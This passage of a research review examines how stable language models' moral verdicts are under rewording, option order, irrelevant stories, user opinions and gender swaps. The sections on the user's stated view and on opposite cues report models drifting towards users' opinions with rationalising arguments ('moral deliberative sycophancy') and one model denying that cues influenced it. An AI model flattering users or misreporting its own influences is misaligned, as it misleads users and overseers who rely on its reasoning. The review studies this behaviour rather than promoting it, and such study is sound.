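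These flips are weaker evidence of inconsistency than flips after small edits. An admission of similar past behaviour is a new fact, and other people's disapproval is some evidence that the narrator behaved badly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that models may have responded reasonably to this information. The narrator's self-defence is harder to justify as a reason for blame, unless the model is judging the narrator's character as well as the act.

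### Changing the instructions

The researchers also kept the story the same and changed only how they asked for the verdict. In the standard format, the model gave its verdict and then explained it. In one alternative, the model explained first. In another, the researchers moved the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message used to tell a model how to behave, and left only the story in the user's message.

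On 100 unedited stories, asking for the explanation first changed about 23% of verdicts, as did moving the instructions. Claude was fairly steady, changing 13% of its verdicts when the explanation came first and 11% when the instructions moved. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved, although it was the most consistent model when the researchers repeated the same prompt. Consistency on a repeated prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's verdicts will stay the same when the prompt changes.

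The researchers also used a larger sample of 1,200 edited and unedited texts. They report 67.6% agreement between the structured formats, with a kappa of 0.55. (Their appendix gives somewhat higher averages for the individual models, from 71% to 78%.)

They conclude that the format affects verdicts more than anything in the story does, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they chose the 1,200 texts so that GPT-4.1's original verdicts were split equally between four categories. Half of the sample were therefore cases where GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one, and these verdicts change especially easily. In the full collection, 56% of verdicts blamed only the other person, and those verdicts are the most stable.

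About 71% of verdicts in a balanced sample changed at least once across all four formats, including free text. Reweighting the sample to the usual proportions of verdicts gives a rough estimate of 58%. The effect of format is still much too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between it and the effect of rewriting the story is probably smaller than in the headline figures.

Longer reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2% of texts when it reasoned at length, and for 67.8% when it didn't. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model based on V3, did so for 61.3% of texts, compared with 58.6% for V3.

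### Position bias and label bias

Many moral tests ask a model to choose between two labelled options. A model has a *position bias* if it favours an option for being first or last, and a *label bias* if it favours an option for its letter or number. Either bias can look like a moral preference if the tester uses only one layout.

Take the version of the day-off case in which another nurse is ill. The tester can present the options "wrong" and "not wrong" in four ways:

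| Layout | First option | Second option | Model that always picks the first | Model that always answers "A" | Model that thinks the manager acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A. Wrong | B. Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Text swapped | A. Not wrong | B. Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Labels swapped | B. Wrong | A. Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Both swapped | B. Not wrong | A. Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

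All three models give the same answer in the original layout. Swapping the options' text exposes both the model that favors the first option and the model that favors the label "A", but it doesn't distinguish between them, because the first option is still labeled "A". To tell the two biases apart, the tester has to move the labels separately from the text.

Testers often average the results over different orders to cancel these biases. This removes the false preference but can make a biased model look undecided. Suppose a tester runs the original and text-swapped layouts 100 times each:

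| Model | "Wrong" verdicts when "wrong" is A | When "wrong" is B | Average | Noise floor within a layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Undecided | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards "wrong" and towards "A" | 90% | 50% | 70% | 34% |

The first two models have the same average, but the first model's answers are completely predictable and don't depend on the case, while the second's may result from weighing the case and finding it evenly balanced. The tester should therefore report the rate for each order as well as the average.

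The third model has both a moral preference and a bias. If the two add on the log-odds scale, the preference is the average of the log-odds in the two layouts. Those are ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 and 0, so the average is 1.1. Without the bias, this model would answer "wrong" about 75% of the time.

In 2023, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, introduced a way to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. They used entropy, which for two options is 0 when a model always gives the same answer and 1 when it splits evenly. The entropy of the averaged answers has two parts:

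$$\text{entropy of the average} = \text{average entropy within each form} + \text{disagreement between forms}$$

In the example above, the model that always answers "A" scores 0 + 1, and the undecided model scores 1 + 0.

Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in six forms, using three templates and two orders of the answer options. Their dataset, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios with a clearly better action and 680 without one. They tested 28 models available by mid-2023, from small open models to GPT-4. Most models chose the better action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones.

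Several small models seemed uncertain even in the clear scenarios, for different reasons. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were confident each time but changed their answers with the form of the question. The smallest Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ models were more consistent across forms but uncertain in each. (The scoring could also create uncertainty, since a model that gave no valid answer to a question received a probability of 0.5 for each action.)

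### Moral Machine prompts

A biased model can also appear to have detailed moral views if the options are unbalanced. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found this problem in a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto. He adapted the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differed in features such as the number, age and sex of the people spared.

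In Takemoto's prompts, Case 1 favoured the larger group about three times out of four. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour saving more lives. It would also have seemed to prefer pets to humans and old people to young ones, because Case 1 favoured them about as often. In the choice between passengers and pedestrians, Case 1 always favoured the same group, so the results couldn't distinguish a preference between those groups from a preference for a case number.

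Oh and Demberg replicated Takemoto's results for Llama 2 7B and then relabelled the cases "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model either gave no valid answer or almost always chose "(B)", and nearly all of its apparent preferences reversed.

They then generated 50,000 balanced scenarios and tested four models from 2023 and 2024 at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows how many valid answers changed from the original prompt:

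| Change to the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Case 1/2" becomes "(A)/(B)" | 53% | 38% | 36% | 20% |
| Labels swapped | 65% | 10% | 39% | 37% |
| Text swapped | 52% | 78% | 43% | 19% |
| "Respond with one word only" becomes a question | 69% | 9% | 30% | 11% |

Mistral's results look like a position bias. It usually kept choosing the same scenario when only the labels moved, but switched when the scenarios changed places. Oh and Demberg instead attribute this pattern to a preference for a label. That would be the right explanation if Mistral had switched when the labels moved.

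Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four models, was the most consistent overall, but it gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of scenarios. This measure is demanding, since a model would score about the same if each of its answers to the other 15 versions independently had an 87% chance of matching its answer to the original.

Oh and Demberg say that a robust model should have a flip rate of 0%. But at a sampling temperature of 0.6, simply rerunning the original prompt would change some answers. This noise might explain much of the 11% change after a question mark was added, but it could hardly explain Mistral's 78%.

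They conclude that the models can't reason reliably about moral dilemmas. The results show that the models' apparent preferences were unreliable, but some of the flips can be explained without poor reasoning. When two groups differ only by sex, a model may reasonably see no moral reason to prefer either. The prompt still requires an answer, so something other than a moral reason has to settle it. It would be a mistake to read that answer as a view about men and women.

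### Scoring consistency across swaps

The four layouts in the day-off example come from a 2024 paper by Zhou, Guo and colleagues, *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models*. They tested twelve models from 2023 and early 2024 on the MoralChoice scenarios, comparing each model's answers in the original layout with its answers after each of the three swaps.

Here are the shares of ambiguous scenarios in which three of the models kept choosing the same action:

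| Model | Text swapped | Labels swapped | Both swapped | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% | Position bias |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% | Label bias |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% | Preference for an action |

Llama 2 13B mostly chose the option labeled "B", regardless of its position or content. If a tester had only reordered the options, keeping each with its label, the model would have scored 90% and looked highly consistent.

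Zhou and colleagues wanted a single score with the effects of bias removed, which they call mitigated symmetric moral consistency, or tSMC. They first measure position bias by how far the score with labels swapped diverges from the other two scores. For label bias, they do the same with the score for both swapped. The measure of divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The final score is

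$$C = \frac{1}{3}\sum_s \tau_s\,(1 - 0.1\,D_s)$$

where $\tau_s$ is the consistency score for swap *s*. The correction $D_s$ combines the two bias measures:

- $D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{label}}$ when the text moves
- $D_{\text{label}} - D_{\text{pos}}$ when the labels move
- $D_{\text{pos}} - D_{\text{label}}$ when both move

After this correction, the twelve models average 84.8% in clear scenarios and 60.7% in ambiguous ones, only slightly below the simple averages of the published scores, 85.2% and 61.7%.

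The formula also has two deeper problems. First, a large gap between the scores for "labels swapped" and "both swapped" raises both bias measures, so a model with only a label bias will seem to have a position bias too. This may be why the paper finds high levels of both biases in Llama 2 13B and 70B, a pattern it can't explain. Second, the signs seem to be reversed. A label bias raises the score when both are swapped, so a correction should lower that score, but subtracting $D_{\text{label}}$ from $D_s$ raises it further.

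The three separate scores are therefore more useful than the combined one. A tester can also avoid label bias by dropping the labels. When Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat its preferred option instead of giving a letter, its average consistency rose from 54% to 72% in ambiguous scenarios and from 78% to 97% in clear ones. Replacing A and B with C and D wasn't a reliable fix, because consistency in clear scenarios fell to 43%.

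All these swaps happen within one prompt. The order of messages in a conversation can also affect a verdict, but a model may then be responding to its own earlier answers.

### Paraphrase and translation

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) ran an early large-scale test of paraphrases in *SaGE*. They had Vicuna-13B write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, then collected free-text answers from eleven models, from the small OPT models of 2022 to GPT-4. A language model then turned each answer into a "rule of thumb", a short moral principle that the answer seemed to follow.

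SaGE scores a model by how similar in meaning these rules are across paraphrases of a question, with higher scores indicating greater consistency. The highest score was 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4. SaGE compares rules rather than verdicts, so 0.681 doesn't mean that 68% of verdicts agreed. Two answers that reach the same verdict for different reasons could score badly, and two opposite rules could seem fairly similar if they used almost the same words. The score also depends on the model that writes the rules, so it isn't comparable with a flip rate.

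Averages can also hide extreme cases. Libert and colleagues, for instance, found a spread of 99 percentage points across paraphrases.

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording, since it changes every sentence while trying to preserve the facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list it among the changes that earlier research found could alter or even reverse moral judgements. If a ward manager in Leeds revokes a nurse's day off, describing the case in Japanese doesn't make his action any better or worse.

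Like other rewordings, a translation may change morally relevant details, for example if the translator has to choose how politely the manager speaks. Bilingual reviewers therefore need to compare the two versions, checking the answer labels as carefully as the story.

Even with a perfect translation, a flip has two possible causes. A model that reads a case in Japanese may also reason in Japanese, so the tester can't tell whether the language of the case or the language of the reasoning affected the verdict. A factorial grid can separate them. Here are some invented rates of "wrong" verdicts:

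| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| **Case in English** | 80% | 60% |
| **Case in Japanese** | 75% | 55% |

In this example, translating the case lowers the rate by 5 points, while changing the language of the reasoning lowers it by 20. A tester who compared only the English–English and Japanese–Japanese cells would see a 25-point difference and might wrongly attribute it to the translation. The tester also needs to check which language the model reasoned in, since it may use English when told to use Japanese.

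### Why clear cases are more stable

An irrelevant change can shift the odds of a verdict by the same factor in every case and still flip the verdict mainly in difficult cases. If a new layout divides the odds of answering "wrong" by three, a 99% rate of that answer falls only to 97%, but a 60% rate falls to 33%, which changes the most common verdict.

The token probabilities in Zhou and colleagues' study fit this explanation. The open models usually gave their chosen label a probability close to 1 in clear scenarios, but the probabilities for several models clustered around 0.6 in ambiguous ones. There were exceptions. Gemma 2B, for example, was very confident even in ambiguous scenarios but had a strong position bias, so confidence doesn't show that a model is responding to the moral content.

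Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether edits are more likely to change a model's verdict when that verdict already varies between runs of the same story. They ran 200 unedited stories 15 times each and scored how much each model's verdicts varied, from 0 (always the same) to 1 (evenly spread over the five verdicts). They estimate that an edit would change the verdict 15–25% of the time at a score of 0.05 and 35–55% of the time at a score of 0.4, depending on the model.

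Flips after small edits were also concentrated in certain stories. Each story had twelve chances to flip, from three small edits each tested on four models. If flips had been spread at random, about 39% of stories would have had none, but 59% had none.

The size of the difference between clear and difficult cases is less certain. The paper gives two flip rates for verdicts that blamed no one, 54% in one place and 30.2% in another. The higher set of rates would also imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the paper reports 12.4%. The order of the categories is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

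Oh and Demberg found the same pattern in scenarios whose groups differed in only one respect. They counted a flip whenever Llama 3.1 70B did not choose the same scenario under all three prompts, so random guessing would produce flips 75% of the time. The average flip rate was 16% for humans against pets and 22% for larger against smaller groups. It was 59% for young against old people and 70% for women against men, where there is much less agreement that either group should have priority.

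They also tried scenarios with no dilemma, in which one option killed people and the other spared them. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99% of the time with the "Case 1/2" labels and 94% of the time with "(A)/(B)". But it answered all 16 versions of the prompt correctly in only 64.5% of scenarios. Its accuracy fell to 79% with the worst layout, which put "(B)" before "(A)".

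## Do irrelevant details or the user's opinion change verdicts?

An emotional but unrelated story can greatly change the verdicts of small models. The most capable models tested seem to ignore small talk, but their advice shifts when the user raises the same considerations in a different order. Most of them also lean slightly towards the user's opinion. The evidence on irrelevant material comes mainly from two studies published in 2026, which at first seem to contradict each other.

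### Emotional stories and small models

Shaw and colleagues put short stories with a positive, neutral or negative mood before moral questions, after screening the stories for moral relevance. They tested three small models and the much more capable GPT-4.1. In one experiment, the models chose between two actions in the MoralChoice scenarios, such as helping or ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The researchers calculated each choice's probability from token probabilities, so the results contain almost no sampling noise.

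The table shows the average probability of choosing the action that followed a moral rule in clear scenarios:

| Model | No story | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's probability fell by 29.7 percentage points after a negative story. (The paper's text gives a mean fall of over 30%, perhaps because it averages by moral rule.) It also fell by about 20 points after a neutral story, such as one about someone untangling their hair after a party, so most of the fall came from adding a story, whatever its mood.

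A negative story may have made Llama's answers more arbitrary rather than more callous. Suppose the story made Llama pick a letter without regard to the scenario 64% of the time. Averaged over both orders of the options, its probability of following the rule would fall to about 67% in clear scenarios, and from 56% to about 52% in ambiguous ones. The actual figures were 66.5% and 51.2%. Separate results for each order of the options would help to test this explanation.

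Qwen's fall is better evidence that mood matters, because neutral stories did not lower its score. GPT-4.1 fell by about one point in clear scenarios, a statistically significant but tiny change. In ambiguous scenarios, its results with and without a negative story did not differ significantly.

Shaw and colleagues also asked the models 500 short questions about whether another person's action was wrong. Reading a negative story first raised Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%, compared with 17% after a neutral story. GPT-4.1's probability rose from 29% to 33% after a negative story and to 35% after a neutral one, so the story's negative tone can't explain GPT-4.1's increase.

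The results were less consistent on 250 longer posts from the forum where people ask who is at fault. Negative stories slightly increased verdicts that blamed everyone, but they cut Qwen's probability of blaming only the narrator from 49% to 12%, a larger shift than Llama's and in the lenient direction. Neutral and positive stories cut it to 22–23%. None of the stories significantly changed GPT-4.1's results.

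Images had much weaker effects. The two small models tested with them shifted by little more than two points at most.

### Small talk and frontier models

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested conversations instead of single answers. They simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

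In each conversation, a scripted user described one of 200 dilemmas, such as whether to buy cheap sweatshop-made supplies for a charity event. The user gave one reason for the action and one against it, then asked, "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). In a sample, its scores exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time, while the humans matched each other 94% of the time.

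In some conversations, the user interrupted with a cheerful remark, for example about the gorgeous weather. This changed a model's average score by no more than 0.027 points. To check that the models weren't just repeating their earlier advice, the researchers had the user in other conversations add a relevant new fact that argued against it. These facts moved average scores by up to 0.66 points in everyday dilemmas. Claude was the least responsive. In dilemmas about AI agents, its score moved by only 0.15 points when the new fact favoured acting.

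The small talk did not change the models' scores on average, but it may have changed them in some dilemmas. The published standard errors imply that the average score for a single dilemma typically rose or fell by 0.09 to 0.17 points, though some or all of that movement could be random.

### What could reconcile the two studies

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Shaw and colleagues | Tennant and colleagues |
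|---|---|---|
| Models | Three small models and GPT-4.1 | Four frontier models |
| Irrelevant material | A story of about 940 characters, in one of three moods | A cheerful remark |
| Position | Before the question | After the model had given advice |
| Reasoning before answering | Off in the main tests | On |
| Result | Probability of each answer | Average score of the final advice |

The two studies' results are compatible where their conditions are most alike. Tennant and colleagues used only positive small talk. In the closest condition in the other study, a positive story changed GPT-4.1's probability of following the rule by 0.1 points in clear scenarios and 0.9 points in ambiguous ones.

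Model capability probably explains part of the difference, since GPT-4.1 was much steadier than Llama and Qwen. Size alone is a poor guide among small models, however. After a negative story, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma fell by 14 points and the 4-billion version by 2, but for Llama the larger version fell further. (The smaller Llama chose the rule-following action only 65% of the time to begin with, so it had less room to fall.)

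Reasoning may also affect how much a story changes verdicts. When Shaw and colleagues let Qwen reason before answering 50 clear scenarios, the fall after a negative story shrank from 7.4 points to 1.2. Telling models to ignore morally irrelevant context was less reliable, cutting Qwen's fall from 11.9 points to 1.8 but slightly increasing Llama's and Gemma's.

The effect of mood on frontier models is largely untested. Tennant and colleagues included an "emotional" condition, which made no difference, but it only put the user's additions in capital letters. Capitalizing a cheerful comment about the weather is much less likely to affect mood than a page about a drunk stranger grabbing your sleeve.

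The distraction's position could also matter. A model distracted partway through a conversation can return to advice it has already given, which isn't possible when the distraction comes first. To separate these explanations, a tester could give a frontier model the same distressing story before the dilemma in some runs and halfway through the conversation in others.

### Order and length without a noise floor

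Small talk had little effect, but Tennant and colleagues found many changes in advice when they altered the structure of the conversation. Swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the advice on whether to act in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the considerations across two messages reversed it in 10–24% of cases. The researchers call this split "duration", although no conversation had more than a handful of turns.

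The excess flip rates are unknown because the researchers did not compare these raw rates with flips from repeated runs of the same conversation. Citing cost, they ran each model at temperature 0 with a single random seed. Hosted models can vary even at temperature 0, as they acknowledge, and scoring errors could add further flips when the advice is finely balanced.

At least some of the effect is real, because random variation would not favour the later consideration so consistently. When the considerations came in separate messages, all four models leaned towards the later one, and putting the reason for acting last multiplied the odds of more favourable advice by about 1.5 to 1.7. When both came in one message, their order made no significant difference to the average.

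The flips attributed to length may partly have the same cause, since splitting the message gives the last consideration extra weight. But these results don't show that order determines a fifth of these models' moral advice.

The order of a conversation can also be relevant. Someone who objects to advice may be revealing what they care about, and Tennant and colleagues suggest that a consideration raised late could hint at the answer the user wants.

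### The user's stated view

To test the effect of the user's opinion directly, Tennant and colleagues had the model first ask what the user thought. The user then said that they should, or should not, take the action, and asked for the model's opinion.

The two Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, which is 2–6.5% of the scale's two-point range. The shift reached 1.5 points in individual dilemmas. Claude showed no significant shift.

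Comparing users who support the action with users who oppose it is fairer than comparing either with users who give no opinion, because both versions contain the same extra exchange, which the no-opinion version lacks. For the three models whose advice shifted, the odds of more favourable advice were about 1.6 to 1.9 times as high when the user supported the action as when the user opposed it. For Claude, the odds were almost equal in the two cases.

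The effects of the user's view are reliable but mostly small. On average, each is below 0.20 points, the limit under which the researchers considered differences practically negligible when testing the weather remarks. The weather remarks had an even smaller effect, so the models treated opinions and small talk differently.

It may be reasonable for a model to shift its verdict somewhat towards the user's opinion, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer and a person's leaning can reveal which outcome they would find harder to live with. Inventing better arguments for whatever the user prefers is harder to defend. Tennant and colleagues call this "moral deliberative sycophancy".

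They used another model to look for language that rationalised the user's choice, such as a claim that a time limit absolves someone of guilt about sweatshops. The model found more of this language after the user had stated a view, but it also found some when the user hadn't, so the measure doesn't isolate attempts to please the user.

### Pairs of opposite cues

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) presented each choice in three ways: with no cue, with an opinion or other cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. In their main task, the model had to choose which of two groups to save from death. The groups contained one to ten people each and differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. A cue might be "I personally would prefer to save poor people", paired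 with the same sentence about rich people.

The researchers tested five models, each with and without reasoning. They also adapted two existing datasets, one about social bias (BBQ) and one about everyday dilemmas (DailyDilemmas). Unlike Tennant and colleagues, they reran every prompt that had no cue:

| Task | Average shift after a cue | Average shift on a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Saving one of two groups | 15.0 points | 1.1 points |
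| BBQ | 17.7 points | 1.7 points |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 points | 2.5 points |

These shifts are too large to be sampling noise. They are also much larger than the effect of the user's view on advice, but the two tests measure different things. Here the model had to answer with a single letter, often with little moral reason to prefer either group. On BBQ, the researchers had also removed the "unknown" option.

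Testing only one of the two cues can be misleading. In the paper's worked example, a model saves the young group 60% of the time without a cue. A cue favoring the young raises this to 80%, but a cue favoring the old raises the old group's share only from 40% to 45%. A tester who tried only the second cue would think the model was hard to influence.

A model can respond unevenly even when it appears neutral at first. Of the conditions with no detectable initial preference, 44% in the main task and 39% on BBQ showed a significant difference between the two directions. After correction for multiple comparisons, these figures fell to 43% and 29%.

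A cue *backfires* when it makes the model less likely to choose the option the cue favours. Two cues backfired in a small pilot on visa applications. GPT-5.2 without reasoning gave priority to applicants from a Christian parish council 89% of the time. This fell to 11% with a note that the office had typically put such applicants first, and rose to 98% with a note that it had typically put applicants from an Islamic centre first.

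Backfires made up 17.7% of statistically significant effects in the main task, 10.5% on BBQ and 0.2% on DailyDilemmas. For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, they made up about three-quarters of significant effects in both the main task and BBQ. When a cue backfired, the models' written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. Favouring the other group may be a sensible response to the visa notes, since past favouritism could be a reason to help that group. These notes are not morally irrelevant, and neither are some of the persuasion cues added to forum stories.

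After a sample of the choices, the researchers asked the model whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence it and, if so, whether this had affected its choice. In 78% of the sampled trials from conditions with a statistically significant backfire, the model identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. This figure pools results from two models and two tasks.

It also applies mostly to GPT-5.2, which gave such denials in 83% of backfire trials in the main task and 75% on BBQ. DeepSeek V3.2 had few significant backfires in the main task and none on BBQ, and its explanations usually acknowledged the cue's effect.

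Many of the denials could be true, because a backfire is a change in a rate over many runs. If a cue lowers an option's rate from 60% to 40%, it may have changed as few as 20 of every 100 choices. The model might have made the other 80 anyway, and a single run can't show whether the cue changed the choice.

In the main task, reasoning reduced the effect of personal preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by an average of 65%. But it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved, which the models often treated as evidence of a hidden rule for the task. So reasoning may make a model less susceptible to a user's opinion while making it more responsive to biased examples.

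### Finding the relevant features

A model can give a poor verdict because it fails to identify the relevant features of a case. Kilov and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers about moral scenarios, drawn from six models and from lay people. The raters judged how well each answer identified the relevant features and reasoned from them, not whether its verdict was correct.

On 12 published scenarios, raters thought that four of the six models identified the relevant features better than lay people. The best was GPT-4o, with an estimated 58% chance of beating the lay answer in a comparison. On 12 new scenarios, which buried the relevant features among incidental details, no model did significantly better and three did significantly worse:

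| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The percentages are converted from the published estimates, and 50% would mean that raters had no preference. The lay answers were strong because the researchers had selected the best of several for each scenario, while they used each model's first answer. On the new scenarios, the models still gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as lay people, which suggests that their main difficulty was spotting the relevant features.

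Irrelevant detail may not fully explain the reversal. The two experiments used different stories and raters, and the raters were mostly North American in the first and British in the second. The published scenarios may also have appeared in the models' training data. A paired test would present the same story with and without the extra detail.

The 2026 follow-up with the MORPH-1K cases used such pairs and found changes in which features the models listed as relevant. These changes are not flip rates, because a model can list different features and still reach the same verdict.

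## Do verdicts change when the people are swapped?

Changing the gender of someone in a story changes a minority of verdicts, often about as many as rerunning the unchanged story would. But the changes can consistently go in one direction. In everyday conflicts, four models blamed narrators more often when the other person was a woman. In emergency cases, two of five models tended to rate patients as less urgent when they were women.

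### Chip and Tyrone

Psychologists have run similar tests on people. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, first asked 238 students which facts about a victim should affect whether it is acceptable to harm them for a greater good. The share who said a feature shouldn't matter was 87% for race, 87% for nationality and 80% for gender, but only 38% for age.

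The researchers then gave 88 students a dilemma in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. Half the students read about a man named Tyrone Payton and 100 members of the New York Philharmonic, and the other half read about Chip Ellsworth III and 100 members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. Liberal students were less willing to justify sacrificing Tyrone than Chip, while more conservative students judged the two cases about equally.

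This design changed the apparent race of both the victim and the people saved. A second experiment, with 176 people, changed only the name of an injured man thrown from an overcrowded lifeboat. Liberals again accepted Chip's death more readily. The name made no reliable difference on average across all participants, so the researchers would have missed the effect if they hadn't asked about politics. When they asked some participants whether a victim of another race would have changed their answers, 92% said no.

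The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The key result in each experiment had a *p*-value of 0.03, and the name "Chip Ellsworth III" sounds rich as well as white, so liberals may have been reacting partly to his apparent wealth.

In a further experiment, 38 students judged both versions one after the other. Their two answers were almost identical (a correlation of 0.98), and all said race shouldn't count. Liberals' answers to both versions still seemed to depend on which victim they read about first. But the published statistics imply that the researchers treated each student's two answers as independent, which would make this result look stronger than it was.

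Uhlmann and colleagues also asked 144 students about a military attack that foreseeably killed civilians. Conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American. But the attackers changed too, since Americans killed Iraqis in one version and Iraqi insurgents killed Americans in the other. The conservatives may have cared about who died, who attacked, or both.

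All these questions differ from the Moral Machine prompts, which ask whom a car should spare. When one of those prompts offers a choice between two men and two women, only gender distinguishes the options, so the model can hardly explain its choice without mentioning gender. Saving the women may be objectionable, but it doesn't contradict any other verdict. A swap test asks whether someone acted wrongly, which a model can answer without considering who the people are, so different answers to the two versions are evidence of a problem.

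### Whose gender changes the verdict?

Sharma and colleagues could separate the effects of the two people's genders because they wrote all four combinations for each of their 11,270 forum stories. Here is how often GPT-5 mini blamed the narrator, alone or together with the other person:

| | Other person is a man | Other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrator is a man** | 14% | 23% |
| **Narrator is a woman** | 13% | 21% |

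Making the narrator a woman lowers the rate of blame by one or two points (down the columns), while making the other person a woman raises it by eight or nine (across the rows).

A tester with only two of these versions could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Blame rises from 14% to 21% when both people are women instead of men, which looks like harshness towards female narrators. In a conflict between a man and a woman, blame falls from 23% to 13% when the narrator is the woman instead of the man. That looks like great leniency towards female narrators, but most of the fall comes from changing the other person to a man.

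The other three models showed the same pattern:

| Model | Blame when the narrator becomes a woman | Flips favouring women | Blame when the other person becomes a woman | Flips favouring women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | −0.9 points | 57% | +2.6 points | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | −1.6 points | 58% | +8.1 points | 84% |
| Llama-70B | −1.0 points | 62% | +3.8 points | 82% |
| Qwen-32B | −1.1 points | 53% | +9.4 points | 73% |

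In one story, the narrator refuses to move near his partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to be worth the cost. All four models cleared him when the partner was a boyfriend, but three blamed him when the partner was a girlfriend. In the girlfriend version, GPT-5 mini assigned fault to both people and criticized him for putting pressure on her career decisions.

Sharma and colleagues also report the effects as changes in odds, which look much larger. A female narrator lowered the odds of blame by 9–52%, depending on the model, and making the other person a woman multiplied them by 2.7 to 9.2. The 9.2 figure is for GPT-5 mini, whose overall rate of blame rose by only about eight percentage points.

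The two figures are compatible because the odds describe the change within a single story. If a story has a 25% chance of receiving a verdict of blame, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to 75%. But if the chance is 0.1%, it rises only to 0.9%. Most of the stories are closer to the second example, so the swap usually doesn't change the verdict. The researchers kept only stories on which at least 70% of forum votes agreed. More contested stories would probably produce more flips.

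Because a swap may turn a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, the grid also helps separate the effect of gender from the effect of couple type. If a model only judged narrators in different-sex couples more harshly, making the other person a woman would raise blame for male narrators and lower it for female ones. Instead, the change raised blame for both by similar amounts.

The effect was weaker in the non-romantic stories, though, where the odds of blame were about 2.1 to 4.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. The narrator's gender still had a significant effect in three of the four models. In the full set, the other person's gender mattered more in conflicts about relationships and communication, and less in family conflicts.

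For 766 of the stories, the researchers also told the models to answer as someone from each of 19 countries. In the three models that produced enough flips to analyse, making the other person a woman increased blame whichever country the model was given. The effect had no clear relationship to gender equality in that country.

The direction of a flip doesn't show which verdict is mistaken. Llama-70B began to blame the narrator in some stories once the other person was a woman. The forum had blamed the narrator in 44% of those stories, compared with 17% of the stories that never flipped. So the model may sometimes have been too lenient when the other person was a man, rather than too harsh when the other person was a woman.

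### Flip rates and reruns

GPT-5 mini's flips, as described earlier, were no more frequent than reruns alone might have produced. The 150 stories that Sharma and colleagues reran allow the same rough comparison for all four models:

| Model | Flips after a gender change | Two runs disagree (estimate) | Flips favouring women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 6.3% | 6–12% | 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 10–20% | 73% |
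| Llama-70B | 5.2% | 2–4% | 73% |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 9–16% | 64% |

When the genders were swapped, Llama-70B and Qwen-32B changed their verdicts more often than rerunning the same prompt would account for. DeepSeek R1 Distill and GPT-5 mini did not, so their results are compatible with gender having no effect.

The direction of the flips is much better evidence. McNemar's test gave significant results for both people's genders in all four models.

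### Names, pronouns and gender words

Testers can change a person's gender in a text in several ways. Changing *only the name* works if the story contains no pronouns for that person, for example when "I shouted at Emma" becomes "I shouted at Thomas". But the new name may suggest differences besides gender. Changing *only the pronouns* avoids this, as long as the person has a name that suits either gender, such as Alex. Changing *both* reads naturally but doesn't show which change affected the verdict.

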